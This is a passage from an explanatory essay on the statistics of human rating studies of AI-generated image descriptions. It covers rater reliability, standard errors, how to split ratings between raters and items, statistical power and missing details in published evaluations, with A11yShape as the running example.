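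Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula on a dataset in which 13 people had rated how similar 353 pairs of words were. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, so the formula predicts 0.95 for the average of 13 ratings. When they collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair, the averages agreed at 0.94.

| Reliability of one rating | Average of 5 raters | Average of 15 raters | Raters needed for 0.80 |
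| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 23 |
| 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 6 |
| 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 3 |

The first row is approximate because it uses a figure close to the designers' alphas, and Wong and Paritosh note that the formula applies only to the intraclass correlation. Fifteen raters aren't quite enough to rank descriptions reliably if ratings of descriptions are about as noisy as the designers' flags, but they are more than enough if a single rating has a reliability of 0.40. *A11yShape* gives no agreement statistic, so readers can't tell which row applies.

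The formula also assumes that raters make their errors independently. If the toolbox's tray is hidden in every picture, a hundred raters will all overlook it, and their average completeness rating will be very reliable but too high.

### Why 120 scores are not 120 observations

*A11yShape*'s 120 scores on each scale come from 15 people rating the same eight descriptions, so the scores aren't independent. One strict rater lowers eight of them, and one description with an obvious error about a padlock lowers 15. A margin of error calculated as if 120 people had each rated a different description would therefore be too small.

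Suppose that scores vary for three reasons, with these standard deviations:

- 0.3 between descriptions, because some are better than others
- 0.4 between raters, because some are stricter than others
- 0.55 for everything else, such as one rater's reaction to one particular description

I made these figures up, but they are plausible. Together they give individual scores a standard deviation of 0.74, the value *A11yShape* reports for avoidance of hallucinations, and a single rating a reliability of 0.16.

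The *standard error* is roughly how far a study's mean is likely to be from the mean that unlimited raters and descriptions of the same kind would give. To calculate it, we divide each squared standard deviation by the number of things it varies across:

√(0.09/8 + 0.16/15 + 0.3025/120) ≈ 0.16

The 95% margin of error around the mean of 4.52 is about 0.3 points, so the true mean could plausibly be as low as 4.2 or as high as 4.8. Wrongly treating all 120 scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.74/√120, or about 0.07, and a margin of only 0.13.

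The difference between the mean scores on two scales may be more certain than either mean. A rater who is strict about hallucinations is probably strict about completeness too, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared strictness. Calculating how much this helps requires the individual scores.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring which ratings came from the same person. They used 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety, and simulated comparisons between two models, one of which they had made worse by randomly altering 30% of its answers. They then calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy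 was 0.019 when they ignored who gave each rating and 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, when they took it into account.

The effect was larger for a collection of social media comments, which the same people had rated in batches of 20. On four of the eight measures, keeping track of who gave each rating increased the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

### More raters or more descriptions?

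Under the same assumptions, we can compare different ways of collecting ratings:

| Design | Ratings | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 raters all score the same 8 descriptions | 120 | 0.16 |
| 5 raters all score the same 24 descriptions | 120 | 0.20 |
| 30 raters all score the same 8 descriptions | 240 | 0.13 |
| 15 raters all score the same 16 descriptions | 240 | 0.13 |
| 15 raters each score 8 different descriptions | 120 | 0.12 |

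If every rater rates every description, 15 raters and eight descriptions is close to the best way to divide 120 ratings. Doubling the number of raters helps about as much as doubling the number of descriptions. But with only eight descriptions, adding raters can't bring the standard error below 0.11.

The last design covers 120 descriptions, so it does better than doubling the panel, without collecting any more ratings. But each description gets only one score, so nobody can calculate agreement or tell a bad description from a strict rater. A sensible compromise would be for everyone to rate a few shared descriptions and for each person to rate some others as well.

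More descriptions help most when a VLM is usually accurate but occasionally makes a serious error. If 5% of its descriptions contain a serious invention, a sample of eight has a 66% chance of including none of them, and adding raters can't fix that. With 60 descriptions, that chance falls to about 5%. More raters help most when people interpret the scale differently, as the designers did, or when a developer needs a trustworthy score for each description.

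Research on other kinds of labels also suggests that the best balance between items and raters depends on the purpose. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated ways of dividing a fixed number of ratings between the two, based on datasets about offensive comments, chatbot safety and job-related tweets. Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the results in *Building better AI benchmarks*. Adding items usually helps more when researchers want to check whether a model matches the majority's answer, while adding raters helps more when they want to capture the full range of opinion, which often takes over ten raters per item. About 1,000 ratings can be enough for a reliable comparison if researchers divide them well.

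These studies compared models on categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic", so their numbers don't carry over directly to ratings of descriptions, but the distinction is still useful. Whether the toolbox has a padlock has one answer, so researchers should probably spend their money on more descriptions rather than more raters. People can reasonably disagree about whether leaving out the rubber feet matters, so a study of completeness may need more raters than a study of inventions.

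### Detecting a difference between two models

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect a real difference, such as one between a new VLM and an old one. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of people prefer one system. A study with 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, but a study with 25 would detect it only about 30% of the time.

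They also examined 117 rating-scale comparisons from a 2019 language-processing conference. The most common design had three raters and 100 items. They estimated its power by simulating ratings with realistic differences between raters and between items, under assumptions of higher and lower variability. With higher variability, which was typical of their data, this design could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more on a five-point scale. Even with lower variability, detecting a difference of 0.2 points took ten or more ratings for each of 100 items.

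Improvements in a good VLM can easily be smaller than that. In the earlier example of a ceiling effect, a fivefold drop in the share of descriptions with an invented feature raised the mean rating by only 0.16 points, which a typical study would probably miss.

If a small study does find a significant difference, the published figure will tend to be too large, because a small difference reaches significance in such a study only when chance exaggerates it. Treating ordered ratings as evenly spaced numbers can reduce power further, according to research that *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites.

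### What papers leave out

Readers often can't check any of this because papers omit basic details. Van der Lee and colleagues surveyed 89 papers on text generation from 2018. Only 55% of papers gave the number of raters, and the median was four. Of the papers with a human evaluation, 12.5% reported agreement. Card and colleagues found that 34% of the experiments they reviewed didn't state how many ratings each item received. By these standards, *A11yShape* has better reporting than average, since it gives the number of raters, their backgrounds and the standard deviations.

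Asking the researchers for the missing details doesn't usually work. When Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, looked for human evaluations to repeat, only 13% of papers were suitable, and all but one of the experiments they selected had flaws. Reiter (2024), a member of the project, writes in *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments* that none of the papers they considered contained enough information to repeat the experiment. These surveys cover generated text in general, so studies of image descriptions may be better or worse.

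A useful report of a rating study would include:

- **The raters:** how many there were, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and what relevant experience they had.
- **The descriptions:** how many there were, how the researchers chose the objects, and how many descriptions each person rated.
- **The task:** the exact instructions, what the raters could see, and the order in which they saw it. It should also state whether they scored all the qualities together, because van der Lee and colleagues cite evidence that this makes the scores more alike.
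- **Agreement:** alpha or an intraclass correlation for each scale, with a margin of error, plus the percentage of identical scores.
- **Uncertainty:** a margin of error for each mean that allows for differences between both raters and descriptions.
- **The plan:** the smallest difference the researchers wanted to detect, and how they decided on the sample size before collecting any ratings.
- **The individual scores:** every score, with an anonymous code for the rater and another for the description.

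Researchers already have much of this information. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) provides a form for recording it, with questions about statistical power and about the evaluators' number, expertise and payment. If space is short, the individual scores are the most useful to report, because readers can calculate agreement and margins of error from them.

### When a small panel is enough

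Some studies need far fewer than a hundred raters. *A11yShape* used its panel to check whether the descriptions were good enough before blind and low-vision programmers relied on them, and a small panel can do that. If half of GPT-4o's descriptions had contained an obvious invention, the chance of eight descriptions all being free of one would have been 0.4%. If each rater had only a 30% chance of noticing a particular invention and judged independently, the chance of at least one of the 15 noticing it would still have been more than 99%. The researchers would then only have to check the lowest scores.

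Low agreement isn't necessarily a bad sign in a check like this either. Van der Lee and colleagues point out that differences between raters can be informative when the goal is to find problems. They also cite research in which experts found textual problems that ordinary readers had missed. A larger panel takes time and money that researchers could instead use for testing with blind users, who may find problems that no number of sighted raters would.

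Even a single rater can be useful. *FATHOMS-RAG* (Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems that answer questions about scientific papers. A program scored each answer for correctness and flagged suspected hallucinations. One outside reviewer then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with the program on three answers from each of 16 sets of results. The average ratings were 4.62 for correctness and 4.53 for hallucinations.

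The second figure is almost the same as *A11yShape*'s 4.52, but it measures whether one person agreed with a program's labels, not how free a text was of inventions. With only one reviewer, agreement between raters can't be calculated, and a second person might have given much lower scores. Still, the check revealed that the program had treated phrases such as "the provided excerpt does not contain" as factual claims when the system was declining to answer.

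A second reviewer might also have questioned how the program defines a hallucination. The program flags any answer that lacks a required phrase, unless the answer is a refusal. If the correct answer is "red, green and blue", it flags "red and green" as a hallucination, although that answer only omits blue.

### Measuring the variation

The standard error of 0.16 depends on assumed standard deviations. The easiest way to improve on them would be for A11yShape's researchers to publish each rater's scores, so that anyone could estimate how much of the variation on each scale came from the raters and how much from the descriptions. Eight descriptions would give only a rough estimate of how much descriptions vary, but 15 raters would give a fair idea of whether some people were much stricter than others.

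A better estimate would need a larger study, in which perhaps 40 people independently rate the same 60 descriptions for both inventions and omissions. The objects described should range from a cylinder on a cube to something as complicated as the bacteriophage. Researchers could then draw random subsets of the data, such as 15 raters and eight descriptions, and measure how far each subset's mean is from the mean of all 2,400 scores on each scale.

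If nearly all the small panels came within 0.1 points, the usual designs would be adequate for most purposes. If they were often off by 0.3, researchers would have to collect more ratings or stop drawing conclusions from small differences. A panel large enough for the invention scale might still be too small for the omission scale.
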